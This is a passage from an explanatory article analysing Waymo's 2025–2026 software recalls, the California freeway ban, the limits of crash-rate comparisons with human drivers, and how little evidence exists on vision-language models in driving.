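|---|---|---|
| 11 to 19 April | 6 | Before the June update |
| 18 May | 7 | Before the June update |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | After the June update |
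| 9 November | 3 | After the June update |

According to Waymo, none of the autumn events caused a collision or an injury. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless vehicles from California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". The ban also followed an incident in which a Waymo tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the ban will last until the company shows that it has corrected the problems. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in other states too, and was still working on a software fix in late November.

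Without the number of closures the fleet passed in each period, the counts can't show whether the June update had an effect. Eleven events would be 1% of 1,100 closures but 0.01% of 110,000. The table also lists only events that Waymo put in its recall reports. The seven vehicles that entered closed lanes on one day may have met the same set of cones. They all ran the same software, so if one vehicle mishandles an unusual layout, the next is likely to mishandle it too, whereas human drivers vary more in how they respond.

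Waymo says it tests software improvements in simulation before releasing them. If it did so here, the autumn events don't necessarily mean the simulator was wrong. Suppose the new software had handled 299 varied simulated closures without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, so a fleet that encountered 5,000 closures in the autumn might have entered up to 50 of them. Waymo hasn't said in its filing how many closures it simulated or how varied they were.

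### Stopping and then moving off

An earlier recall involved a different kind of error. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that vehicles that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing red lights could set off again before the lights went out. In its explanation, Waymo mentioned features that keep its vehicles from holding up priority vehicles. A feature that is useful for letting a fire engine pass may therefore have contributed to a dangerous decision near a school bus.

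Waymo released a fix in November 2025, before filing the report. Austin's school district counted at least five more violations after the fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after its release.

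A collision on 8 May 2026 had a similar sequence, according to the account of Waymo's recall filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. One of the police officers directing traffic at a junction waved a Waymo to a stop, and it stopped. Then passing traffic hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the Waymo moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo completed the software update for the fleet on 6 November.

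In both cases the vehicle could stop correctly and make its mistake several seconds later. It would still pass a simulated test that ends when it stops, or an open-loop test that checks only its plan at the moment the officer raises a hand. The tester has to keep the run going, hide the officer for a few seconds and see whether the vehicle waits.

### How often the fleet crashes

The recall figures count vehicles with the defective software, not vehicles that failed on the road. For both the flood and the construction recalls, the filings give 100% as the estimated share of vehicles with the defect, because every recalled vehicle had the same software. Only a few of them drove into water or a closed lane.

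Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. It divides the number of crashes of a given severity by the distance driven without a human at the wheel, then compares this rate with an estimated human rate for similar driving. In December 2025, with well over 100 million driverless miles, it claimed more than a tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries. By August 2026 the total had passed 200 million miles, and the company's latest claim, which Rivers cites, is 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

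Serious crashes are so rare that the percentage has a wide margin of error even over such a distance. Suppose comparable human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes and the fleet had two. The reduction would be 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from 82% to 99%, and any value in that range would be a large improvement.

The human rate is harder to establish. Human drivers fail to report many minor crashes, so comparing minor crashes can make an automated fleet look worse than it is unless researchers correct for the missing reports. The mix of roads also has to match, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. An average human rate includes crashes by drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it is easier than beating the attentive reference driver in Waymo's simulations. A regulator might care about either comparison.

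Outside checks are limited. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) mentions the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Adjusting for distance matters because the number of accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. But the falling rate is only a comparison with Waymo's own past, and the company's claim about human drivers still rests mainly on a benchmark it chose.

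The comparison also can't settle the question of deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 275 million miles even for a fleet with no deaths, and the August total is still below that.

A low crash rate is consistent with the recalls, because a vehicle that enters a construction zone and hits nobody adds miles to the crash comparison but no crashes. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways only in November 2025, and it drove roughly half of its total distance before then. A low crash rate on city streets is weak evidence of safety around freeway roadworks, where workers stand close to fast traffic and a single failure could kill several of them.

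### What the language model does in a Waymo

Waymo describes its system as having a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data and supports immediate reactions. The slow part is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and then fine-tuned on driving data. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the vehicle's path. The full models are too large to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them and runs those on board.

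Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside an open lane. The fast part of the system may detect enough room to pass, while the vision-language model (VLM) can send a signal that prompts the vehicle to turn round or take another route. In August 2026, Waymo called these signals "hints" and wrote that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness.

On this account, Waymo's system just about meets the definition of a language-model driving agent, since the VLM can influence what the vehicle does. But its crash record is almost no evidence of the value of language. Lidar, detailed maps, the validation system and remote assistance could explain most or all of that record, and Waymo's descriptions include no comparison of the fleet with and without the VLM. The recalls are no more informative, because the filings don't mention the VLM. It may have missed the closed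 lanes or recognised them and had its hint overruled.

In August, Waymo used interpreting an officer's hand signals as its main example of what VLMs are good for. It was still about ten weeks from completing its fix for the fault behind a crash in which a vehicle stopped for such a signal but did not retain it. Better recognition alone would not have prevented the crash, because the vehicle had recognized the signal well enough to stop.

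### Road evidence on vision-language-action models

There is much less evidence from VLAs in real traffic. XPeng and Li Auto, two Chinese carmakers, market driver-assistance systems that they describe as VLAs, and NVIDIA offers its Alpamayo models to carmakers. As of late 2026, there appears to be no independently verified crash rate for any of them. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* reports a successful drive in a test vehicle. The drive shows that the model can run on a real road but doesn't establish its failure rate.

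Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developing networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands, and reports the companies' claim that these networks can reason like humans. That description doesn't establish how much language pretraining the networks have, so their results aren't necessarily evidence about VLAs.

Cars with VLAs will accumulate distance quickly if carmakers sell many of them, but a human driver will be in charge for most of it. UNECE has separate rules for such driver-assistance systems, with their own annex on the credibility of simulation. Under these rules, the driver remains responsible and has to watch the road, so approval of a VLA would not mean that an authority had accepted it as a driver.

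Human drivers also make the crash record hard to interpret. Suppose a carmaker reports one crash per 5 million kilometres with its VLA switched on. If drivers took over once every 500 kilometres, they did so 10,000 times for each crash. If one takeover in 1,000 prevented a collision, the system alone would have crashed about 11 times over that distance. Drivers also tend to switch such systems on where driving is easy and off near roadworks, which lowers the crash rate and removes many of the rare events from the data.

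An outside reviewer judging the VLA itself would need the distance driven on each type of road, the sensor recording around every takeover, and the software version in use. The reviewer could then rebuild the takeovers in simulation and let the VLA continue driving, provided the simulator had passed its own check against real vehicles.
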